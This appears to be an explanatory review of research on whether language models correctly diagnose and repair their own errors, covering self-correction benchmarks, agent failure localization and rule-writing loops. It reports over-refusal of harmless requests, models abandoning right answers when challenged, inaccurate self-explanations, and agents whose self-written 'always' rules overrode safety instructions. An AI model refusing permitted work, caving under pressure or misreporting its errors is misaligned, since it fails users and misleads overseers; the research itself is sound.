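# Whether language models correctly diagnose the causes of their own errors

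## What diagnosing an error involves, and why rules depend on it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they make mistakes such as getting sums wrong, inventing references, refusing reasonable requests and helping with dangerous ones. Because a model can comment on any text, including its own answers, developers often ask one to explain why a mistake happened and write a rule against repeating it. They then add the rule to the prompt (the text a model reads before it answers) or to the data for further training. If the model has named the wrong cause, the rule may do nothing or do damage.

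### From a mistake to a rule

The procedure is a loop that starts when a model fails and a person, a program or another model notices. Someone then has to find where the answer went wrong, explain why, turn the explanation into a principle (a general rule in plain language) and give the model that principle before it tries again.

In *IterAlign*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) built a complete version of this. They sent hostile questions to small open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to provoke bad answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out the bad answers, and GPT-4 read them and wrote principles. The small model then revised its answers with the principles in its prompt, and Chen and colleagues trained it on the revisions before repeating the process. Harmlessness improved by up to 13.5 percent. Here the small model is the student, which makes the errors, and GPT-4 is the teacher, which reads them and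 writes the rules. One model can also be both student and teacher. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) lists 22 principles that the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated, many of them about "clarity". Neither role assignment shows whether a stronger teacher diagnoses better, which can only be tested by changing the teacher.

The loop matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because it changes where an assistant's principles come from. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write the principles in advance, and the model judges its own outputs against them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) stresses that anyone can inspect such a document. Chen and colleagues object that a hand-written list carries its drafters' biases and gaps in knowledge, so they derive the principles from failures instead. The content of the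 principles then depends on a model's account of what went wrong. They prompted GPT-4 for a verdict on each answer and, if the verdict was negative, for "very specific principles, rules or constitutions", but not for a cause. Any diagnosis GPT-4 made was therefore only implicit in the rules it wrote, and nobody could check it.

### Noticing, locating, explaining, repairing

Correcting an error involves four abilities, and a model can have one without the next. Detection is judging that an output is wrong. Localization is identifying the first step that went wrong. Diagnosis is stating what caused the error, and repair is changing something so that the error stops.

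Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, tested the first three separately on 1,821 recorded runs of agents, which are models that work through a task step by step in an environment. The tasks ranged from text adventures to travel planning. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, both well behind the current best models, noticed that something had gone wrong about 94 percent of the time, though this was easy because the collection was chosen for its failures. They answered all three questions correctly in sequence for fewer than 30 percent of the runs.

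Finding the step where an error began is harder than it seems, partly because people tend to look where the damage is visible. In 47 failed coding runs, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that only 6 percent of the decisive steps were edits to the code. Most were reads made early, while the agent was still exploring. Judges put 31 percent of their labels on edits, where the agent wrote down a wrong idea it had formed earlier.

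Identifying the right place without the right cause seems to help very little. The BenchTrace experiments also tested whether agents that had been through one failure avoided a similar one later. For failures confined to a single step, agents avoided the repeat in 48.5 percent of cases when the place and cause were both right, and in 37.3 percent otherwise. When the place was right, whatever the cause given, they avoided it in 34.6 percent of cases, a lower rate than in the remaining cases. Subtracting the cases where both were right leaves 382 with the right place but the wrong cause, and in those agents avoided the repeat about 21 percent of the time. This is a correlation, and some failures may be hard both to explain and to avoid, but the result is consistent with a wrong explanation of the right step misleading agents.

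A sound diagnosis can also fail to produce a repair. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied teams of agents running on GPT-4o, one of which got stuck trying to find a paper linked at the bottom of a news article. The proposed fix was to have the browsing agent go straight to the bottom of the page. This was sensible, but the agent had no tool for jumping there. It scrolled once, and the run failed again. The team could solve the case after the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files.

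That kind of obstacle is common enough to limit what rules can do. *Failure as a Process* (2026) attributes 57.9 percent of coding agents' decisive errors to false or unchecked beliefs and 32.8 percent to missing knowledge or ability. A sentence in a prompt can direct an agent to check an assumption, but it is much less likely to supply a missing skill.

### What makes a diagnosis correct

A diagnosis is correct if removing the stated cause, while holding everything else fixed, prevents the error and others of its kind. Correctness depends on the result of this intervention, not on whether an expert finds the explanation convincing.

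Researchers on agents have made the first half of the definition precise. Write R = 1 for a run that succeeds and R = 0 for one that fails. *CORRECT* (2025) calls a step in a failed run a decisive error if replacing that step with a correct one would turn R from 0 to 1, and it looks for the earliest such step. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a control. In a simulated back office of an online shop, they restore the exact state before the suspect step, insert the action that the diagnosing model proposes, and let the original agent carry on alone, five times over. Then they do the same with the agent's original action. The score is a difference:

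causal repair = success rate after the proposed action − success rate after the original action

The second term removes the successes that the agent would have had anyway on another try.

This still doesn't single out one cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy fixes the run, and so does correcting the refund. Both answers are valid for their purposes, but "read the current policy before refunding" is a better rule than "refund this customer the right amount" because it also helps the next customer. This is why the second half of the definition covers other errors of the same kind.

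*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to that second half. It divides an explanation into four parts: the faulty or missing action, the point where it occurs, the condition that triggers it, and the correction. It then tests the explanation on "sibling" tasks, which keep the trigger but change the context. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet and never saves the report. A sibling might ask for a database query with the result saved in another format. If the agent again computes the result but doesn't save it, that supports the explanation. The paper tested 119 explanations this way, across a range of 2025 and 2026 models. For 48 of them, the predicted failure recurred in no sibling. For only 20 did it recur in at least two thirds of three or more siblings, and the evidence for the rest was weak or insufficient.

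An explanation that doesn't recur in other runs may still be true of its own run, but it gives no grounds for a general rule. Recurrence shows that the trigger matters, but not that the correction works.

The definition also shouldn't imply that every failure has only one cause. Ma and colleagues found that several interventions could each make the same failed task succeed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes runs that fail with no single decisive mistake, and others that succeed despite containing a mistake.

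### An invented example: one refusal, three rules

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault known as over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The following invented case is similar.

A patient asks an assistant, "Does chemotherapy kill healthy cells too?" The assistant refuses to answer because the question contains the word "kill". Three models each diagnose the refusal and write a rule, and the developer tests each rule on three requests.

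| Stated cause | Rule | The chemotherapy question | "How do I kill a frozen program?" | Which medicine would poison a relative unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reacted to "kill" and ignored what the person wanted | Judge a request by what the person wants to do, not by single words | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| The assistant lacked current knowledge of cancer drugs | Check that medical facts are up to date | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
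| The assistant is too cautious about medicine | Never refuse a medical question | Answers | Refuses | Answers |

The rule about up-to-date facts takes up room in the prompt and changes nothing. The rule against refusing medical questions is worse because it works on the case that prompted it, so a developer who tested only the chemotherapy question could not tell it from the correct rule.

Changing the supposed cause shows whether the word "kill" or the medical subject triggers the refusal. The model stops refusing the original question when "damage" replaces "kill", even though the subject is still medicine, and it refuses a question about software when "kill" is added.

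Real models do pick up reactions of this sort. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace them to the harmful requests used in safety training. These requests also contain innocent wording, such as "can you help me" or "create a video", which the model learns to connect with refusal. To test this diagnosis, they stripped the harmful part out of the training requests and taught a modified Llama 3 model to answer what remained. The model refused 95.75 percent of a set of school maths problems when its safety training included about 22,000 general harmless examples, but 0.99 percent when it included 248 examples matched to the suspect wording instead. However, the share of harmful requests that got through on one test rose from 1.36 to 7.95 percent.

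Current assistants seldom fail as crudely as the invented one. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o explicitly refused 0.44 percent of open-ended medical questions across nine languages, and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent.

The harmful rule has closer parallels. In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, K. S. and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite the safety instructions around another after each batch of failures. Neither of their two models refused any of a first sample of 25 safe but alarming-sounding prompts, so the over-refusal they were trying to reduce was in harmless tasks involving tools. Their main conclusion was that clauses written to reduce over-refusal act as permissions, though most of the differences they measured were not statistically significant. *SEABench* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that update their own standing instructions. These agents often behaved unsafely when an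 "always" or "default" rule they had written took priority over the original safety instruction.

### Better scores and convincing explanations

Even a rule that does nothing will sometimes appear to work, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks from 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems, with the model's randomness setting at zero. The same failure recurred in 67.97 percent of the reruns. Most of the others must have failed in some new way, since none of the restart methods they compared repaired more than 6.90 percent of the failures within three attempts. But a developer watching for one error would have seen it disappear in about a third of the reruns without adding a rule. In the simulated shop, Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step with the agent's own original action, and 27.7 percent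 of those continuations succeeded.

A rule can also help for a reason unrelated to the diagnosis behind it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined an earlier experiment on constrained writing, in which a model's score rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after it reviewed and revised its drafts. The review prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When the original prompt included the fuller description, the model scored 81.8 before any revision. Better instructions could therefore explain the gain, even if the model had no insight into what was wrong with its drafts.

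A plausible explanation is weak evidence of a correct diagnosis, because language models write fluent explanations whether or not they have found the cause. In one of the DoVer cases, the agents had to find out when a Florida train was due in Pompano Beach. GPT-4o attributed the failure to the browsing agent's inability to locate a data file, which is a typical problem in such runs. But the agent had already opened the file. When Ma and colleagues told it to open the file anyway, it did so, and the task still failed. Over three sets of tasks, such tests refuted between 14 and 24 percent of the explanations and confirmed between 15 and 35 percent. Many of the rest stayed undecided because the agents never carried out the proposed fix.

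Consulting more models is at best a partial remedy. Canale and Soulis measured how often each of 13 recent models picked the step that the other models favoured, and how well its corrections worked. The rank correlation between the two was 0.43.

### What the diagnosing model already knows

Experiments on self-correction differ in how much information the model gets about its error before explaining it, and results from one setup do not apply to another.

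The task is hardest when the model has to judge its own answer and detect any error without help, which Huang, Chen and colleagues call intrinsic self-correction. The model may change an answer that was right, and in their 2023 tests it often performed worse after trying to correct itself.

In other experiments, the model learns that its answer was wrong because the experimenter compares it with the known correct answer, the oracle label, and asks for a revision only if they differ. The model then doesn't have to detect the error itself. It also has no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, since it is never asked to reconsider right answers. On a multiple-choice question, learning that an answer is wrong also eliminates an option.

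The setup that gives the model the most help shows it the correct answer. Comparing the two answers makes it easier to find where they differ, but it can also lead the model to reason backwards and present the most obvious difference as the cause. In the invented example, a model that sees a full and accurate answer about chemotherapy could easily conclude that the assistant lacked medical knowledge. The correct answer shows that the assistant should have replied, but not why it refused.

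Canale and Soulis tested the same models with and without telling them that a run had failed. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points on causal repair when it was given complete runs and told that they had failed, and 30.6 points when it was shown the same runs as they unfolded, without being told the outcome. Three other models showed no clear difference. Models in the second condition also couldn't see the later steps, so not being told the outcome may not explain the whole gap.

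Comparisons between a student and a teacher need the same care. In IterAlign, the teacher, GPT-4, received answers that another model had already marked as bad. If a student reviews its own work without such marks and does worse than the teacher, the marks may explain the difference.

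## Revising an answer without outside feedback

A model that can diagnose its own errors should be able to improve an answer by rereading it. Several reports up to 2023 seemed to show models doing this. Huang and colleagues re-examined those reports in a 2023 paper on intrinsic self-correction and found that the improvement disappeared when the models had to decide for themselves which answers needed revising.

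### The 2023 experiment

The experiment used three collections of questions. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA has everyday questions with five options each. HotpotQA contains questions that combine facts from several documents, which the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. To save money, Huang and colleagues gave the other models random samples of 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA.

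Each model first answered the question. On the first two collections, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then received the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and after that an instruction to improve the answer based on those problems. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 received a more neutral instruction, to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect" and report any serious problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last column, the models revised only the answers the experimenters knew to be wrong.

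| Model and questions | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
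| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

No model improved by revising its answers without outside feedback. Some of the losses could be chance, since GPT-4 Turbo's final drop on CommonSenseQA amounts to two questions out of 200. GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop on the same dataset was too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are usually somewhat relevant, so looking for problems with an answer can easily push a model towards one of them. In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly answered that a fencing thrust with a sharp sword would cause a puncture wound. In its review, it wrote that fencing swords are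 usually blunt and changed its answer to "competition".

One objection is that telling a model to find problems implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues' mildest prompt asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct and explain. GPT-4 Turbo then lost only half a point on GSM8K, or one question, but Llama 2 fell from 64.0 to 24.0 percent on CommonSenseQA after one round. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that revision works with fair prompts and a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. But Huang and colleagues had already used a neutral prompt and zero temperature with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, so those conditions weren't enough for these two models, though they may be necessary.

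### How oracle labels made revision look successful

The last column of the table reproduces the earlier successes. The original experiments with two well-known revision methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used oracle labels to decide when to stop revising, so scores could not fall.

Some of the rise requires no insight. On CommonSenseQA, a wrong first answer leaves four options. Someone who picks one at random, and picks again from the other three if that is wrong, will find the right answer half the time. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 75.8 percent to 87.9 percent, while the model reached 89.7 percent after reviewing its reasoning. It would raise GPT-4's accuracy from 82.0 percent to 91.0 percent, but GPT-4 reached only 85.5 percent.

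Guessing doesn't help on maths problems with numerical answers. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ran with enough randomness that a second attempt at these problems would sometimes succeed after the first had failed, and the experiment used the label to keep the correct answer.

Revision also requires extra calls to the model, which could instead be used for majority voting, a simpler method in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo read and criticize each other's answers. On the full GSM8K test, a single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time. With six responses, debate reached 83.2 percent and voting 85.3 percent. With nine, debate reached 83.0 percent and voting 88.2 percent.

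A single model revising its own answer was not compared directly with voting. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.1 percent after one round of revision, which took three calls, while a vote among three answers from a slightly earlier version of the model scored 82.5 percent.

### When revision raises accuracy

Whether revision helps depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of those right answers that revision spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The right answers after revision are the ones that were right and survived, plus the ones that were wrong and improved:

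new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Revision changes accuracy by (1 − a)c − ab, where a is the original accuracy, so it raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is larger than ab.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and revision spoils 5 percent of its right answers. It loses 4 right answers on average, so revision raises its score only if it fixes more than 4 of the 20 wrong ones. That means c, the share of wrong answers fixed, must exceed 0.20. If a model gets 95 right and spoils the same share, it loses 4.75 on average and has only 5 wrong answers to fix, so c must exceed 0.95. A reviewer with c just above 0.20 would slightly raise the first model's score but lower the second's by almost 4 points. Oracle labels remove this problem because only wrong answers are revised, so b, the share of right answers spoiled, is zero.

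Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same condition as a stopping rule, so the model revises again only while c/b is larger than a/(1 − a). They model repeated revision as a process in which answers switch between right and wrong. If b and c stay constant, accuracy settles at c/(b + c), whatever its starting value. With b at 0.05 and c at 0.20, that level is 80 percent, so a model that started at 95 percent would get worse with each round.

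*Confidence v.s. Critique*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, also distinguishes a model's confidence in its correct answers from its ability to correct its wrong ones. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) similarly treats self-revision as one of several operations that can correct or corrupt an answer.

### Why models give up right answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, measured b directly. They asked models 3,270 factual yes/no questions and followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The models included o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, two early reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The paper reports accuracy and the share of right answers that were changed to wrong ones. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures using the formula above.

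| Model | First accuracy | Accuracy after revision | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Fixes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% | 23% | 31% |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 37% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 68% | over 100% |

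Changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question always fixes it, so these figures also indicate how well the models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B changed 68 percent of its wrong answers and 59 percent of its right ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The o1-preview model did much better, changing wrong answers at nearly three times the rate of right ones. Its accuracy still fell by almost five points because it started with five times as many right answers as wrong ones. A model with a modest ability to detect its errors can therefore still lose accuracy when it revises its answers.

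Zhang and colleagues found that the follow-up question works much like a contradiction. When they decoded the answer that Llama 3 8B favored at each layer, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." produced very similar patterns. They also deleted parts of the prompt to measure how much each affected the answer. When a model abandoned a right answer, the follow-up usually had a larger effect than the original question.

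Zhang and colleagues tested this diagnosis by repeating the original question at the end of the follow-up, so that it came after the challenge. GPT-4o's loss shrank from 4.9 points to 0.5, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 20.4 to 17.2. The explanation seems to account for most of GPT-4o's loss but little of Llama's.

A small amount of training helped more. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT models on 10 examples, and Llama on 4, in which a model keeps a right answer after being challenged. After that, none of the models changed a right answer to a wrong one. Revision then raised accuracy by 4.1 points for GPT-4o but only 0.7 for Llama, so GPT-4o was still correcting about a quarter of its wrong answers and Llama about 2 percent. Llama had mostly learned to keep its first answer, right or wrong. GPT-4o apparently had some ability to find its errors, but before the training its tendency to give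 in when challenged had cancelled out the benefit.

Revision did more damage in longer tasks. In a text-based simulation of household chores, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35.1 to 14.2 percent after revision. One model first put two pillows on a sofa by carrying them one at a time. On its second attempt, it tried to pick up both at once, which the simulation doesn't allow. Zhang and colleagues call this perfectionism, and they describe other failures as overthinking or cognitive overload. They chose these labels by reading the records and comparing their lengths. They didn't remove the supposed causes to see whether the failures stopped, so the labels are better taken as descriptions than as diagnoses. The fine-tuning that worked well on yes/no questions raised GPT-4o's success rate after revision only from 14.2 to 14.9 percent here.

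All of these results date from before mid-February 2025. Zhang and colleagues later tried a few questions by hand on an updated GPT-4o, and it seemed less likely to change its answers.

### Where revision has helped

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which presented the CorrectBench benchmark at the NeurIPS conference, is the large study most favourable to self-correction. It tested a range of revision methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

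Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) did well on average without outside feedback. Self-Refine has the model criticize and rewrite its answer, following worked examples. It raised accuracy from 75.1 to 81.8 percent on competition maths and from 18.6 to 40.7 percent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. CoVe has the model write questions that check its answer, answer them separately, and then revise. It reached 37.4 percent on GPQA. RCI, which had once relied on oracle labels, changed scores by between −5.3 and +5.9 points. Reflexion without its tools lowered scores by 10 to 19 points on five of six datasets.

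Part of CoVe's advantage may come from splitting the work into small checks. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier success with prompted self-feedback, except on tasks whose answers break down into separately checkable parts.

The gain condition explains much of the pattern. Tie and colleagues report that, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CoVe fixed 31.6 percent of wrong answers on GPQA and spoiled 8.1 percent of right ones. On HotpotQA it did better on both counts, fixing 52.1 percent and spoiling 6.7 percent. But Claude's first answers were right 32 percent of the time on GPQA and 88 percent on HotpotQA. With these figures, the formula gives a gain of about 19 points on GPQA and 0.2 points on HotpotQA.

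CorrectBench's headline gains come largely from GPQA, where the starting score looks odd. GPQA normally offers four options, so blind guessing should score 25 percent, yet the models averaged 18.6 percent. On GSM8K, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 63 percent, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 82 percent. Some first answers may have failed because of formatting or unclear instructions, in which case some of the gains from revision would not reflect better reasoning. CorrectBench also doesn't compare revision with majority voting, even though CoVe used about two and a half times as much text as a plain answer on the maths problems.

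The Self-Refine prompt for maths contains worked examples that attribute an error in the code to "lack of understanding of the question". The model learns from these examples to start with a stated cause and then look for a matching error, so a higher score under this prompt is not evidence that the model found out why it had gone wrong.

### Reasoning models mostly confirm their first answer

Reasoning models often recheck their work unprompted, and many people have credited the models' success to this habit. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-20b. They used another model to mark every point where a solution reached a possible answer, and human checkers who reviewed a sample of the marks agreed with about 94 percent of them. They counted everything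 between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

Over 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Most reflections followed answers that were already right, so only a minority could have corrected an error. Final answers were still 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy rose from 89.1 to 90.6 percent, which cut its errors by about one-seventh. These models satisfy the gain condition mainly because they rarely change a right answer to a wrong one. Reflections made up between 17 and 48 percent of all the text the models generated.

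Kang and colleagues also start their count only at the first possible answer. If a model notices halfway through a proof that it has dropped a minus sign and fixes it, they treat the fix as ordinary reasoning. Their result therefore concerns revisions to a finished answer and provides little evidence about corrections made before that point.

### Can training teach a model to revise?

One objection is that most of these models never learned to revise. The 2024 survey concluded that large-scale fine-tuning enables self-correction. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) cites 2024 work in which Kumar and colleagues trained for self-correction using reinforcement learning, where a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

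Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, offer some of the best recent evidence. They had models solve maths problems and criticize their own solutions, then trained the models only on the critiques that proved correct. They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring each response from 0 to 10. The scoring instructions penalized invented errors and rewarded critiques that pinpointed a mistake and proposed a valid correction.

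A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 averaged 58.5 percent on four tests before this training, 61.7 percent after the first stage and 65.1 percent after the second. A control version, trained on the same amount of its own correct solutions without critiques, averaged 59.1 percent. The full training raised the model's GPQA score from 47.1 to 57.0 percent, even though all the training problems were mathematical.

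Practicing criticism evidently made the model better at solving problems, but it is less clear whether the model got better at revising. Wang and colleagues measure reflection by the share of reflective phrases that appear in responses with a correct final answer. That share tends to rise whenever a model gets more answers right, even if the reflections changed nothing.

Results from Kang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly improves a model's first answer, not its later reflections. They compared two models before and after reinforcement learning on maths. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution from later reflections rose by 0.1 and 0.3. They also fine-tuned small models on solutions in which a reflection had fixed a wrong answer. Whatever the proportion of such solutions in the training data, the models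 followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4 to 6 percent of the time.

A reward aimed specifically at the second answer might still work. For now, the ten examples that taught GPT-4o to keep its right answers are arguably cleaner evidence that training can improve revision, because Zhang and colleagues measured the answers before and after revision separately. But that training worked by making GPT-4o change fewer right answers to wrong ones, and didn't teach it to find errors.

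### Which ability failed?

The models in these experiments are well behind the best models of late 2026. Better models get more first answers right, which makes the gain condition harder to meet on any fixed set of questions. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports such a case with questions about physical constants. Frontier models' first answers were nearly all correct, and correction made their results slightly worse, even though the correcting step supplied the true value for any claim it flagged.

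The same paper splits each of the two rates into two factors. To fix a wrong answer, the system has to flag it and then repair it, so c is the detection rate multiplied by the repair rate. To spoil a right answer, the system has to flag it by mistake and then break it while rewriting, so b is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the rate at which those rewrites break the answer. A low c can come from poor detection or poor repair. If a model never learned an obscure chemical fact, noticing that its answer is wrong won't help it produce the right one.

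Huang and colleagues attributed failed revisions to poor error detection, concluding that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". Their oracle results suggest that detection was only part of the problem. Even when the experiment selected the wrong answers for revision, GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed only about 35 percent of its errors on GSM8K in up to two rounds. It may have misdiagnosed the remaining errors, or diagnosed them correctly but failed to fix them. Accuracy after revision doesn't show which happened, so researchers have to supply outside information, such as the location of the error, a review by a different model or, for code, test results.

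A successful revision also does not show that the diagnosis was right. In one problem from the 2023 experiment, Christina invites 16 people to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each, so she spends $24. GPT-3.5 Turbo subtracted the four absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which counts the absences twice and gives $18. On review, it said its mistake had been to state that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest. That figure comes straight from the question, so anyone who wrote a rule from this explanation would warn against a correct figure. The model then reworked the problem and reached $24. Huang and colleagues present this as an example of successful self-correction, which it is as far as the answer goes.

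## Finding the step where the reasoning went wrong

If models revise badly because they can't tell where they went wrong, their revisions should improve when someone shows them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this by measuring how often models could find the first wrong step in a written solution, and how much the answers improved when the experimenters pointed out that step.

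### Short reasoning problems

PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model from 2023, wrote the collection's 2,186 solutions one numbered step at a time. The problems were of five kinds: sorting words alphabetically, keeping track of objects as they are shuffled, working out an order from clues, arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets. Tyen and colleagues chose them because mistakes in such problems are hard to dispute. For four of the five kinds, at least three people read each solution from the top and stopped at the first wrong step, since later errors might only follow from it. They agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the solutions to the bracket problems.

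A wrong step doesn't always produce a wrong answer. In one example, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step, but its final answer listed all four words in the right order.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9 percent. PaLM 2, reading its own solutions, managed 24.7 percent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 14.8 percent. The results depended heavily on how the models were asked, because each extra question is another chance to raise a false alarm. On the bracket problems, GPT-4 recognized 98 percent of the error-free solutions when asked once about the whole solution, but only 14 percent when it reasoned about each step separately. Reasoning step by step also raised its success at locating real errors from 7 to 44 percent, so some of the apparent skill at finding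 errors is just a greater readiness to report them.

For the second part, Tyen and colleagues deleted the incorrect step and had PaLM 2 write a new one from the steps before it, with more randomness than usual. They sampled up to eight versions to get one that differed from the original, and PaLM 2 then finished the solution. As a control, they repeated the procedure at a randomly chosen step. The figures are percentages.

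| Problems | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Order from clues | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

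Using the true location of the error clearly helped, but "can correct them" in the title overstates the result, since most wrong answers stayed wrong on every kind of problem. The procedure also involved no diagnosis. PaLM 2 was not shown its wrong step or told that there had been one, and it tried again from the last correct step. This is useful for repairing an answer, but it produces no explanation that anyone could turn into a rule.

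Even with perfect error locations, correction helps only when repairs outweigh damage. Tyen and colleagues calculate that their method would raise accuracy on the shuffled objects from 50 to 68.6 percent, but lower it from 99 to 92.8 percent. When they mixed true locations with false ones, repairs outweighed damage for most kinds of problem once 60 to 70 percent of the locations were right. No model located errors that accurately overall. They also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 on four kinds of problem and tested it on the fifth, holding out each kind in turn. It beat the prompted large version on four of the five, but its best score was 37.7 percent.

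### Hints that models wrote for themselves

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) seems to find the opposite, that pointing to the error makes correction worse. Li gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and collected their 346 wrong solutions. Each model then judged its own wrong solutions and tried to correct them, with and without a hint about where the error was.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
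|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognized as wrong | 17 (57%) | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) |
| Corrected without a hint | 5 (17%) | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) |
| Corrected with a hint | 8 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) |
| Corrected within three rounds | 6 (20%) | 114 (68%) | 90 (61%) |

Hints made two of the three models substantially worse, but Li's abstract reports that they hurt all three. The third, DeepSeek-Chat, made 5 corrections without hints and 8 with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

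However, the hints Li gave each model were the model's own guesses about where its mistake was. Li doesn't report how often the guesses were right, so the study has no score for localization, although it was meant to separate detection, localization and correction. Going by Tyen and colleagues' results, many of the guesses were probably wrong. A model told to look for an error in a correct step may well introduce one there and leave the real error uncorrected.

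This mostly reconciles the two studies. Being given the true location of an error helped PaLM 2, while two of Li's models did worse when they used locations they had written themselves. Even random locations helped PaLM 2 somewhat, perhaps because it tried again without the old step, whereas Li's prompt for unaided correction left the whole wrong solution in the context. The two studies tested correction on only four models, all well behind the current best, so it's hard to say how general either result is.

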